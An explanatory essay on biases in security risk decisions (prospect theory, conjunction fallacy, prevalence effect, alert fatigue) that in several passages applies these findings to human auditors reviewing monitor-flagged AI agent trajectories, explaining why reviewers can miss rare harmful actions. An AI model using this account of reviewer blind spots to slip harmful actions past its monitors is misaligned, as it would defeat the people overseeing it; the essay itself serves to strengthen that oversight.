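Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose when results are uncertain. It predicts, for example, that most people will take a certain gain over a slightly better gamble, but will gamble to escape a certain loss. In *Biases in Security Risk Management* (2021), De Wit, Pieters and colleagues gave 13 of Kahneman and Tversky's original choices to 69 security professionals, recruited mainly at Dutch conferences and a company that installs security systems. On 10 of them, the professionals' answers did not differ significantly from those of the original participants. On the other three, the professionals favored the same option as the original participants, but by a smaller majority.

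The professionals also answered versions about security incidents. One version replaced the choice between a certain €3,000 and an 80% chance of €4,000 with a choice between a certain 70% cut in incidents and an 80% chance of a 95% cut. The next table shows how often people chose the option with the worse expected result in three pairs of choices.

| Choice in the money version | Original participants, money | Professionals, money | Professionals, security |
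|---|---|---|---|
| Gain €3,000 for certain, or have an 80% chance of €4,000 | 80% | 75% | 54% |
| Lose €3,000 for certain, or have an 80% chance of losing €4,000 | 92% | 84% | 43% |
| Have a 25% chance of losing €3,000, or a 20% chance of losing €4,000 | 42% | 54% | 25% |

The professionals did much better when the results were incidents. They may find it natural to count incidents and compare averages, but the instructions may also have helped, since de Wit and colleagues told them their main goal was to minimise security risk. Either way, stating a decision in terms of the harm that defenders want to reduce may improve it.

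The professionals made nine security choices with two options each, and they picked the option the bias predicted 66% of the time. In several of the questions that option also had the better expected result, so the 66% isn't an error rate. For example, choosing a 20% chance of a 95% cut over a 25% chance of a 70% cut counts as following the bias, even though the average cut is 19% for the first option and 17.5% for the second.

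A better test is whether people contradict themselves. When professionals chose between a 20% chance of €4,000 and a 25% chance of €3,000, 62% chose the €4,000 option. Another question offered the same overall odds in two stages. The first stage had a 25% chance of success, and anyone who passed it would get either an 80% chance of €4,000 or a certain €3,000, depending on which they had chosen before the first stage. Only 17% chose the €4,000 option. Most people seem to have ignored the first stage and been attracted by the word "certainty". De Wit and colleagues point out that the same habit could mislead a defender who judges the last of several layers of protection without considering the earlier ones.

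Neither years of experience nor specific security training significantly affected how often professionals followed the predicted biases. People with more general education followed them more often, but only eight participants were in the least educated group, so this difference may be due to chance. The professionals did weigh cost against benefit. Roughly nine in ten would buy a €100,000 measure expected to cut incidents by about 70% to 76% on average, compared with 41% when the expected cut was only 18% or 19%.

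### How likely is an attack?

Defenders aren't given the probabilities at work, so *Bias and noise in security risk assessments* (de Wit, Pieters and van Gelder, 2023) tested 166 professionals on realistic cases. In one, a drug company developing a COVID-19 vaccine had discovered an attempt to steal information. Participants chose whether it was more likely that organised criminals were behind the attack, or that organised criminals were behind it and wanted the vaccine research. The second can't be more likely, because whenever it is true, the first is true too. Yet 74.5% chose the second, including 81.6% of those in cybersecurity and 58.8% of those in physical security.

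Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Some people may have read the first option as "organised criminals who wanted something else", which would make their answer reasonable. To avoid that problem, de Wit and colleagues also ran a test in which each person estimated the likelihood of either a short or a detailed version of the same event. In a case about theft from a drug company, the average estimate was 57.1% for the short version and 69.6% for the version that named a suspected type of attacker, a target and a method. In the second case, which described a ransomware attack to the cybersecurity group and drug trafficking to the physical security group, the extra detail made almost no difference.

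The professionals also disagreed. Their estimates for the short version of the theft case ran from 0% to 100%, and the middle half ranged from 32.5% to 80%. With this spread, two randomly chosen professionals would differ by about 30 percentage points on average. The description gave almost no information about the company's defences, so they may have imagined different ones. But organisations often have to rank risks from equally thin descriptions, and a ranking based on one person's estimates will depend heavily on who that person is.

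About two-thirds of the professionals said they were confident in their likelihood estimates always or most of the time, but only about a third said they knew the exact likelihood that often. More experienced people were somewhat more confident and felt less need for further information, though these correlations were weak (about 0.16 to 0.23). Experience may also have improved some estimates, but the cases had no correct answers to check them against. An organisation shouldn't take a senior person's confidence as evidence that an estimate is right.

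A list of things to consider may help more. In *Individual Preferences in Security Risk Decision Making* (2022), de Wit, Pieters and van Gelder asked professionals which features of a risk matter to them, first in an open question and then by asking them to rate and rank a list. *Security Risk Assessments* (de Wit, 2024) reports that only 24% thought of the safety of employees, customers and visitors without a prompt, but about three in four put it in their top ten after seeing it on the list. Only 34% put likelihood in their top ten. The survey shows that experienced people can forget things they regard as important. It doesn't prove that a checklist would improve their decisions, because it measured only what they say they consider.

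### Security experts in a budget game

In the tabletop game Decisions & Disruptions, a team protects a small hydroelectric company with a power plant and an office. In each of four rounds, the team receives $100,000 of game money and buys defences such as firewalls, staff training and software upgrades, which cost between $20,000 and $50,000 each. After each round, a game master announces attacks from a fixed script, and their effects depend on what the team has bought.

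In *The best laid plans or lack thereof* (2021), Shreeve, Hallett and colleagues analysed 208 games with 948 players. A large British organisation had run the games for police forces, government departments, banks and other businesses. Overall, 30% of teams went bust. The next table shows results for the main types of team.

| Team members | Number of teams | Went bust | Average loss if not bust |
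|---|---|---|---|
| Security specialists only | 35 | 20% | $174,000 |
| Police only | 26 | 23% | $170,000 |
| Students of security or forensics only | 21 | 28% | $175,000 |
| Risk specialists only | 6 | 33% | $141,000 |
| Mixed backgrounds | 103 | 32% | $156,000 |

None of these groups differed significantly from the overall averages. The specialists went bust less often, but with only 35 teams, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 37%. A dramatic advantage is therefore unlikely, but a useful one is still possible. Mixed teams did no better than teams whose members all had the same background, so adding other kinds of expertise wasn't enough to improve decisions.

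Shreeve and colleagues transcribed the discussions of eight teams of security experts. Only one team analysed the threats systematically. The others relied more on instinct and familiar products, and often agreed that the company needed a firewall without discussing what it would stop. All 208 teams in the full sample bought a firewall for the plant, usually in the first round. On average, teams bought upgrades for the office computers in the third round or later, and 60 teams never bought them.

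One expert defended buying firewalls by imagining what the boss would say if the company were attacked without one. Buying what everyone expects is a sensible way to protect one's job, even when another purchase would protect the company better. The score is also an imperfect measure of skill, because the organisers based the script on their own priorities and a British government scheme for basic security. A team that prepared for different attacks could have reasoned well and still lost money.

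Shreeve and colleagues report that Frey and colleagues, who created the game, had found much the same in 12 earlier games. Security experts did no better than managers or computer scientists, and players tended to ignore new information and stick to earlier decisions.

### Patching and spending in real organisations

Real organisations' choices are harder to judge than moves in a game. Heartbleed, for example, is a flaw in widely used encryption software that became public in 2014. It still affected more than 200,000 machines in November 2020, although fixes had long been available, according to George Mason University's *The Cybercriminals Are Winning. Why Don’t Consumers Care?* (2022). Two of the university's researchers, Nirup Menon and Pallab Sanyal, attribute weak security largely to economic incentives, because companies see little return on security spending and customers would rather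 pay for extra features.

A company that neglects security for this reason is ignoring the harm to others, not misjudging the risk to itself, so training its staff to estimate probabilities better wouldn't change that. Other machines may have stayed vulnerable because the owner didn't know they ran the software, or because an update would have interrupted essential work, and the total doesn't separate these cases from simple neglect.

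The order in which a company fixes its flaws is just as hard to interpret. A company that first patches flaws with high severity scores while attackers are using one with a lower score may be overreacting to the scores. But it may also be following a contract that sets deadlines by score, or it may not know which flaws attackers are using. To identify bias, researchers would need cases in which defenders knew which flaws were being used, were free to choose what to patch first, and faced similar costs for each patch.

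Defenders' views of their budgets are also hard to interpret. Beebe, Young and Chang (2013) report that nearly one in three security practitioners think their organisation spends too little on security. They may know about risks that senior managers overlook, but they also benefit from a larger budget. Their complaint is compatible with the overspending seen in experiments, since an organisation can spend too much on reducing one risk and nothing on another.

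Comparing spending with breaches doesn't show whether professionals make the same mistakes either. Research by Sharad Borle and Ravi Sen, as described by Rice University's business school, linked investment in certain security measures to a higher risk of data theft. The measures probably didn't cause the thefts. Organisations that attract thieves have good reason to spend more, better detection uncovers more thefts, and some organisations increase spending only after a breach.

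Spending after a breach can be rational, because the breach shows that someone wants to attack the organisation and has found a way in. It becomes a mistake if the organisation pays only to prevent a repeat of the same attack and neglects more serious weaknesses. Some expert teams in Decisions & Disruptions made this mistake, reacting to an attack with expensive purchases that left other needs unfunded. Others kept to their earlier plan as if they had learned nothing from the attack.

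Experience may do little to correct such errors because security forecasts are hard to check. As de Wit and colleagues explain, if a professional gives an attack a 15% chance, whether it happens doesn't show if the estimate was right. Checking the estimate would take many similar cases, which are hard to find because attackers keep changing their methods.

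## Do people overrate rare attacks or overlook them?

The security professionals who priced gambles offered about three times the expected loss to avoid a small risk, as probability weighting predicts. Yet baggage screeners and doctors who read mammograms, whose job is to find rare dangers, miss many of them. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the professionals were told the probability. A screener forms an impression of the danger from thousands of harmless bags and must then decide whether one particular bag is the exception.

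### Reading the odds and learning them from outcomes

People tend to give rare events too much weight when they read the probabilities, and too little when they learn from outcomes. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) demonstrated it with 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half of them read descriptions of pairs of gambles. The other half saw only two buttons on a screen, and each press showed one result from the gamble behind that button. They could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money.

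The next table shows how many students chose the option with the better average result in three of the six pairs.

| Better option | Alternative | After reading the odds | After sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 points for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |

The choice between losses is the closest to a security decision, because the student can accept a small, certain loss to avoid a rare, larger one. Most students who had read the odds accepted the certain loss, but most who had sampled did not. Experience doesn't always lead to worse choices, though. With the 80% chance of winning 4, the rare event was winning nothing, and the students who gave it little weight chose better. Over all six pairs, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage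 points.

Small samples explain much of this. Students pressed a median of 15 times per pair, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the choice between losses, all 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Students also seemed to give more weight to recent results. The second half of a student's presses predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

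The gap is smaller in the wider literature. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points. On the same measure, the gap was about 20 points when one option was certain and the other risky, and almost zero when both were risky. An auditor's decision looks more like the first kind, because escalating a flag takes a fairly predictable amount of time, while dismissing it carries a small chance of letting harm through. In choices of that kind, the gap also widened as the rare event became rarer.

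Researchers disagree about whether people underweight rare events only because they see too few of them. Fox and Hadar proposed this explanation in 2006, and Barron and Ursino (2013) argue against it in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. Wulff and colleagues tested it by selecting choices in which the frequencies people had seen were within 10% of the true ones. A gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data. The evidence that recent results count for more is weaker, since 10 of 21 studies found that pattern, nine found no effect of order, and two found that early results counted for more.

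Telling people the odds at the start may not stop them from overlooking rare losses. When people choose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tend to accept the certain loss at first. After fewer than five rounds of feedback, they prefer the gamble.

### What an auditor learns from 500 cases

Suppose an auditor reviews 500 flags from a queue in which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Each case has a 99.9% chance of being harmless, so the chance that all 500 are harmless is

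0.999^500 ≈ 0.61.

The auditor therefore has a 61% chance of seeing no harmful case. Reading that many trajectories would take ten weeks at about 50 a week, the rate at which Anthropic's researchers were reading them.

There is also a 30% chance of exactly one harmful case, which would make harmful cases look twice as common as they are, and a 9% chance of two or more. Across many auditors, the observed rates would average out to the correct one, but most auditors would have no direct evidence that the queue contains anything harmful. An auditor would need to review about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one. If ten auditors who had each reviewed 500 cases shared their experience, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of them had seen a harmful case.

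This calculation assumes that auditors recognise every harmful case they see. If they miss 30% of harmful cases and never find out, the chance that an auditor knows of none after reviewing 500 cases rises from 61% to 70%. The auditor counts each missed case as harmless, so the queue seems safer than it is.

A more precise monitor changes the auditor's experience as well as their workload. In the earlier example, where a filter raised precision to 1.4%, an auditor reviewing 500 cases would expect to see seven harmful ones and would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing none.

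### Why do stated probabilities get too much weight?

Small samples can't explain why the security professionals overpaid, because they were told the exact probability. Overreaction to small stated risks is one of the best-established findings in the psychology of choice. Data Colada, a blog about the quality of behavioural research, gives the example of people paying more than $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100, and says the finding has been replicated dozens or possibly hundreds of times. Researchers disagree about the cause. People may really care more about a small risk than its probability warrants, or they may struggle to work out what a gamble is worth and make a predictable mistake.

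Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested these explanations by removing the risk. Participants valued ordinary lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of $25 for certain. That mirror is worth exactly $2.50, so attitudes to risk should not affect its price. People still misvalued mirrors in much the same way as lotteries, often to the same degree. Those who made larger errors with mirrors also made larger errors with lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like probability weighting comes from how hard the lotteries are to value.

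*Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment* (Banki and colleagues, 2025) argues that people priced lotteries and mirrors similarly because the experiment was confusing. It found that 75% of participants had made errors on the comprehension questions, and that the similarity came from this group. These participants also preferred a plainly worse option 5 to 10 times as often as participants in previous studies. If they thought a mirror was a lottery, they priced the two alike because they misread the instructions.

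Oprea replied that some of the criticisms refute claims he did not make. In *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, he adds that prospect theory has always been a description of behaviour, and that economists have long been unsure exactly what it describes. Another critic accepts that tasks without risk can produce the pattern, but denies that this counts against probability weighting. The comprehension errors are a serious weakness in the experiment, but they don't show that people value lotteries without mistakes. Someone who finds percentages confusing in a laboratory may also be confused by them in a risk report.

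The remedy depends on why managers overweight small risks. If they do so by mistake, software that calculates the expected loss should reduce what they are willing to pay. If it is a preference, a manager who knows the expected loss will still want to pay three times that amount. The organisation would then need a rule about how much to pay for protection, since a manager's personal dislike of small risks is a poor reason to spend its money. Oprea's account also implies that managers could overvalue a measure that protects exactly 5% of their machines, even though no chance is involved.

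The attack-graph experiments fit somewhat better with the overspending being a mistake, because the students' estimated weighting may partly reflect confused answers. The experiments can't settle the question, but an organisation could get some evidence by telling some of its planners the expected losses and comparing their spending with that of the others. A large difference would suggest that the overspending came from difficulty with the calculation.

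### Missing a rare target in plain view

Auditors have to recognise harm as well as estimate how common it is. People recognise targets less reliably when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

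*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that older vigilance experiments used signals that appeared briefly and vanished, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. These misses therefore didn't come from looking away at the wrong moment. A trajectory also stays available, so an auditor too can miss something that was there to read the whole time.

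Expertise doesn't remove the effect. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe compared how expert readers of mammograms did with the same cancers in two settings. The readers missed 30% in ordinary clinical work and 12% when cancers were common. In North American screening, only about three or four women in every 1,000 have breast cancer. Because the cancers were the same, the gap can't be due to harder clinical cases, although readers may also have behaved differently because one setting was a test.

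Wolfe and colleagues also studied newly trained airport screeners, who searched five sets of bags. Banned objects were frequent in the fourth set and rare in the others. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that the screeners detected more of them in the fourth set, and that the improvement carried over to the fifth. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that baggage screeners have missed as many as 95% of targets in the field, but field figures like this don't isolate the effect of rarity.

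People can miss a rare type of target even when targets in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may have been hard to recognise for other reasons. Still, an auditor who regularly catches careless deletions could be much worse at noticing a kind of harm that occurs once a year.

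The effect also appears with email. In a simulated office job, participants each handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so each halving of the rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount. At the 1% rate, each person saw only about three attacks, so individual miss rates are very uncertain.

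The experiment suggests that as email filters stop more attacks, people become worse at catching the rest. A monitor that selects suspicious AI actions for human review has the opposite effect on reviewers, because harmful cases are more common in their queue than in the agent's work as a whole. But if a developer adds software that blocks the obviously harmful actions, reviewers will see fewer harmful cases and may miss more of those that remain.

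### A higher threshold for suspicion

People could miss rare targets because they become less able to tell them from other cases or because their threshold for reporting one rises. Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no decisions, separates this ability, called sensitivity, from the threshold.

Suppose an auditor's suspicion of each case is a number. Harmless cases average 0 and harmful ones average 2, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The next table shows what happens as the auditor raises the threshold while sensitivity stays the same.

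| Threshold | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases escalated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

If *b* is the share of harmful cases in the queue, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

1 + ½ ln[((1 − *b*)/*b*) × (*F*/*M*)].

When half the cases are harmful and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1. When 1% are harmful and the errors are still equally bad, it is 3.3. At that threshold, an auditor misses 90% of harmful cases but makes only about 95 mistakes in 10,000 cases, compared with nearly 1,600 at a threshold of 1. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at a 1% rate is 1 again. An organisation that judges auditors by overall accuracy encourages them to use the wrong threshold, because in a queue with one harmful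 case in 1,000, an auditor can be right 99.9% of the time by dismissing everything.

Experiments support the idea that the threshold moves. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The comparisons were between conditions in which 1% to 30% of trials contained a target, most often 2% to 5%, and conditions in which about half did. The threshold averaged 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data and small studies reported larger effects, a common sign that journals favor striking results.

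Experiments suggest that people miss rare targets because they raise their threshold for answering "yes", rather than because they get used to answering "no" and do it too fast. Schneier, in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes a study that put targets in 98% of simulated bags. False alarms rose, as they should if people had lowered their threshold, but people didn't answer "yes" faster even though it was now the frequent answer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which forcing people to answer more slowly also failed to help. Of seven attempted remedies, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they raised false alarms too, which again suggests a lower threshold.

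People also have a threshold for giving up. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading model in which a searcher decides both how much evidence identifies a target and how long to look before answering "no". When an auditor reads a long trajectory, stopping early could matter as much as demanding too much proof, because the harmful command may come later.

### Feedback can strengthen the effect

Caruso and colleagues found larger, not smaller, threshold shifts in experiments that gave feedback after every decision. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that "no" was right, so people learn to expect no target. The researchers found no such effect when feedback came as a summary after a whole block of trials, but all the data on such summaries came from one publication.

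Without feedback, people sometimes make the opposite error. In experiments where they sort items that differ by degrees, they may start to include milder cases in a category when clear examples become scarce. Researchers call this prevalence-induced concept change. The effect was weak in a task with skin lesions. In experiments on driving hazards and cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback mostly removed the usual bias but did not reverse it.

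Auditors rarely learn whether they were right to dismiss a case, so laboratory studies that give constant feedback may exaggerate how many harmful cases auditors would miss. Auditors also both search long records for a single dangerous command, which is like looking for a weapon in a bag, and judge whether something like a careless deletion is bad enough to count as harmful. The same auditor might overlook a rare dangerous command and, after months without a serious case, begin to escalate trivial ones.

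### Planners and auditors

Planners usually read about a rare attack in a description, such as a percentage in a risk report or a scenario with a named attacker, while auditors see it, if at all, as one case among hundreds of harmless ones. Planners may therefore spend too much on a threat that auditors in the same organisation let through. This is an inference from experiments with gambles, images and email, none of which tested people who review AI actions or compared them with planners.

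The division between planners and auditors has exceptions. A planner whose company has gone ten years without a breach also has experience that makes attacks seem unlikely, and an auditor who caught a harmful action yesterday may be unusually suspicious today. How people learned about a risk probably predicts their error better than their job title does.

A general warning to take rare attacks more seriously could help auditors but make planners overspend further. Planners need to see the expected loss next to the probability, so they know how large a loss to expect from a 5% risk. Auditors need to know what harmful cases their colleagues have found and how many false alarms the organisation will accept to avoid one miss. Experience can override stated odds within a few rounds, so auditors may also need to see harmful cases more often, which planted test cases can provide.

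## What do repeated false alarms do to analysts?

When an analyst ignores a real alert after dismissing hundreds of harmless ones, people often blame alert fatigue, the decline in attention and response that follows many alerts, most of them false. The term doesn't explain what caused the decline. The analyst may have had too little time, stopped noticing a familiar message, learned to distrust the tool, or lost concentration late in a shift. Field studies leave little doubt that many analysts receive more alerts than they can read, but the evidence that false alarms alone make analysts miss attacks is much weaker.

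Even a formal definition of alert fatigue can mix causes with effects. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, defines alert fatigue as occurring when at least one of three measures exceeds what a centre tolerates. One of them is the false positive rate, so a centre whose tool raises too many false alarms would have alert fatigue even if its analysts still caught every attack.

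### Four causes and their remedies

Suppose an analyst closes a real alert about a malicious file after four seconds. With 300 more alerts waiting, the analyst may have had no time to read it, and would have investigated it on a quiet day.

Habituation is an automatic weakening of the response to a repeated stimulus. An analyst may barely take in an alert that looks like hundreds of earlier ones, even if those earlier alerts were correct.

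Alternatively, the analyst may have read the alert and decided it was probably wrong, because this tool nearly always is. That is a judgement about the tool, and it is often reasonable.

Analysts may also miss attacks because they have been monitoring for hours. In a simulated network-monitoring task, people detected fewer attacks as the session went on. They also did worse when attacks were rarer and when events arrived faster.

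| Cause | What it predicts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Analysts skip or skim alerts when the queue is long, and recover when it is short | Fewer alerts, more staff, automatic handling of simple cases |
| Habituation | Responses weaken to alerts that look alike, and partly recover after a break or a change in appearance | Fewer repeats, varied presentation |
| Reasoned distrust | Responses weaken to tools with a poor record, and rest makes no difference | More precise alerts that include the evidence |
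| Loss of vigilance | Responses to every kind of alert weaken during a shift | Shorter sessions and more breaks |

The wrong remedy can waste money or do harm. Hiring more analysts gives each one more time per alert, but they will still learn that the tool is usually wrong. Changing how its alerts look would make analysts read more of the alerts without giving the analysts a better reason to act.

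### More alerts than anyone can read

The best measurements of a real alert stream come from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It analysed 115 million alerts from a network monitoring tool at the University of Illinois's National Center for Supercomputing Applications between 2018 and 2022. From December 2020, the tool produced about 25,000 alerts a day. Software handled 45% of them automatically, which left nearly 14,000 a day.

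If all nine members of the centre's security team had worked eight hours a day, seven days a week, and done nothing but read these alerts, they would have had 19 seconds for each. The centre also received alerts from other tools, but the researchers couldn't count those. With this workload, even fully attentive analysts who trusted the alerts would have to leave most of them unread.

Only 0.01% of the alerts came from successful attacks. Another 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers, meaning that the tool correctly detected what its rule described but the activity was legitimate. The researchers couldn't explain the remaining 24%.

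The 0.01% figure makes the analysts' task look harder than it was, because one attack can set off many alerts. In November 2021, an intruder entered a server through a database account that had no password, then used the server to scan other networks. This set off 1,101 alerts, probably nearly all of the 1,114 that Yang and colleagues linked to successful attacks in that period. The server produced 1,100 alerts in four hours, compared with 0.14 for a typical machine. An analyst who saw alert counts per machine would not have had to find one true alert among 10,000.

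The first alert came at 3:44 a.m., and an analyst blocked the server at 7:11. The delay fits a pattern in the centre's records, which go back to 2002. More attacks began outside working hours than during them, but staff discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m. The centre operates around the clock but has fewer staff at night, which seems a likely cause of some delays. The records don't show whether the night staff were also tired.

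Even if analysts had paid better attention to the network alerts, those alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks during the four years.

A centre can also reduce the number of alerts by rewriting the rules that trigger them. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules created more unnecessary work if they relied on indirect signs of an attack, put no limit on repeated alerts, or did not separate successful attacks from failed ones. Rules that matched very general characteristics also created more work, but security staff believe such rules catch more attacks, so narrowing them may let some attacks through. One centre applied the study's principles and reduced its workload without losing coverage.

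### Correct alerts about harmless events

The claim that 99% of security alerts are false positives comes from one lead analyst's estimate of the alerts at one security operations centre (SOC). Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) reported it in *99% False Positives*, for which they surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, mostly in Britain. One survey respondent reported that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another that 50 in 200 were.

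The researchers conclude that most of these false positives are benign triggers. One centre's customer sold a piece of furniture whose name matched "drop table", a database command that attackers use to delete data, so each sale sent the centre an alert about an attack on the database. Other alerts correctly identified outdated software that companies had chosen to keep.

To avoid alerts like these, a detector would need information about what the organisation permits. Greater accuracy wouldn't help, because the detector already correctly identifies what happened. The same applies to a monitor that flags an AI agent for deleting files at the user's request.

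Several interviewees described a distrust of alerts that seemed reasoned. One said he couldn't have "really high respect" for a tool that didn't show why it had produced an alert. Analysts had more confidence in alerts that combined several sources and in rules they had written for their own network. Habituation alone wouldn't explain why their trust depended so much on where an alert came from.

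Analysts who distrust alerts don't always dismiss them. Those who worked for outside customers sometimes escalated too many because they feared fines or looking incompetent.

The interviews can't show how many attacks analysts missed as a result. Managers helped choose the participants, and analysts who have stopped noticing certain alerts may not know it.

### What analysts check before deciding

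Two recent studies observed analysts' decisions directly. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) asked five junior analysts at a commercial centre to think aloud while they worked. All five were interns with about three months' experience. They investigated 200 alerts, each assigned to two of them. Real attacks were too rare, so the researchers replayed traffic from ten attacks through the centre's sensors, which produced 22 of the alerts.

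Earlier work by some of the same researchers identified four kinds of information that an analyst should consider. The next table shows how often the interns obtained each kind, including when they recalled it from memory.

| Information | Alerts they should dismiss (356 investigations) | Alerts they should escalate (44 investigations) |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule detects, and whether it is relevant to the customer | 49% | 80% |
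| Related or earlier alerts | 48% | 50% |
| What the affected machine was doing | 97% | 98% |
| Evidence about the attack itself | 54% | 89% |

In 24 investigations, interns cited a 404 error, which means a web page doesn't exist, as a direct reason to dismiss an alert. This can be an efficient shortcut, since a machine can't download a malicious file from a page that isn't there. Other shortcuts are riskier. Interns often said that a kind of alert was common, but in only one case did anyone look up how often it had occurred. Their impressions came from three months of experience, which is a small sample for judging rare attacks.

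Exhaustion probably doesn't explain these results. The interns skipped evidence even though they reviewed only 20 alerts per session, with a researcher present, and about one alert in nine was worth escalating, a far higher share than in ordinary work. This suggests that they had learned the shortcuts as a normal part of the job.

Kersten and colleagues then built a panel that listed the four kinds of information and fetched some of it automatically. Four other interns used it for 36 investigations. On alerts that deserved escalation, they looked at related alerts every time and took a median of 5.5 steps, compared with 8 in the first study. On harmless alerts, they took no fewer steps than the first group and sometimes kept looking after they had enough evidence to stop. The researchers measured what information the interns gathered, not whether their decisions were more often correct. The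 two groups also worked a year apart.

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, measured whether analysts' decisions were correct. They gave 12 full-time analysts at a European centre 30 minutes to judge six real cases from that centre, four of which were false alarms. The analysts could use their normal tools and had to write down a reason for each decision.

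The analysts made 72 judgments and got 60 right, or 83%. Someone who called everything a false alarm would have scored 67%. On the two real threats, the analysts were right 19 times out of 24.

Analysts gave both the right answer and a valid reason in only 22 of the 72 decisions. All 12 analysts recognised that a scheduled scan by one of the company's own servers was harmless, and eight correctly explained why. Eleven recognised that activity by some software developers was harmless, but only one gave a valid reason. Some analysts confirmed that they had decided because the activity felt normal.

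Analysts may have known more than they wrote, because people can't always explain what they know and five minutes per case left little time for writing. But an analyst who relies on familiarity may dismiss an attack that resembles ordinary work, and a high score on familiar alerts wouldn't reveal this weakness. More experienced or more confident analysts did not reliably give better explanations. Many analysts complained of missing information that was available in the logs or the centre's database of machines, so they may have needed better help finding it.

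### Experiments with more and fewer false alarms

The effects of false alarms are hard to isolate in field studies, because security centres with more false alarms differ in other ways too. Layman and Roden (2023) therefore varied the share of false alerts experimentally in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They recruited 52 people through computing courses and a security office at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, and analysed results from 51. Each person judged 50 alerts about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within an implausibly short time.

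One group saw 25 real attacks and 25 false alarms, and the other saw 7 attacks and 43 false alarms. Participants did not know these numbers and received no feedback during the main task.

| Result | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks escalated, on average | 78% | 69% |
| Alerts judged correctly, on average | 75% | 76% |
| Escalated alerts that were real attacks, on average | 80% | 42% |
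| Median time for the task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The groups did not differ significantly in the share of attacks they escalated, and the median was slightly higher in the group with more false alarms (86% against 83%). But each person in that group saw only seven attacks, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Most of the fall in the precision of escalations, from 80% to 42%, occurred because a smaller share of the second group's alerts were real attacks. The averages imply that the first group wrongly escalated about 28% of harmless alerts and the second about 23%. If the first group had kept the same hit rate and false-alarm rate on the second group's alerts, only about 31% of its escalations would have been real attacks, close to the second group's median of 33%. In this scenario, false alarms wasted senior analysts' time but did not make the participants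 noticeably worse at telling attacks from harmless logins.

Participants who saw more false alarms spent about 21 seconds on each alert, compared with 16 in the other group. This is hard to reconcile with habituation, which should make people dismiss alerts faster. These participants may have checked more carefully, or harmless alerts may have taken longer to resolve. However, the session lasted about an hour, far too short to reproduce months of false alarms.

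Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019) even suggest that false alarms can help, in an earlier account of this research titled *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*. They argue, partly from personal experience, that analysts become comfortable with high rates of false alarms because these show them what normal activity looks like. This opinion fits the interns' reliance on what they had seen before.

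Other experiments show that people adjust their responses to how reliable an alarm is. In the research that Layman and Roden review, people who learn that an alarm is right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time comply with it about that often. People who can check an alarm do so more often when they know it is unreliable, while those who can't check tend to either obey every alarm or ignore them all.

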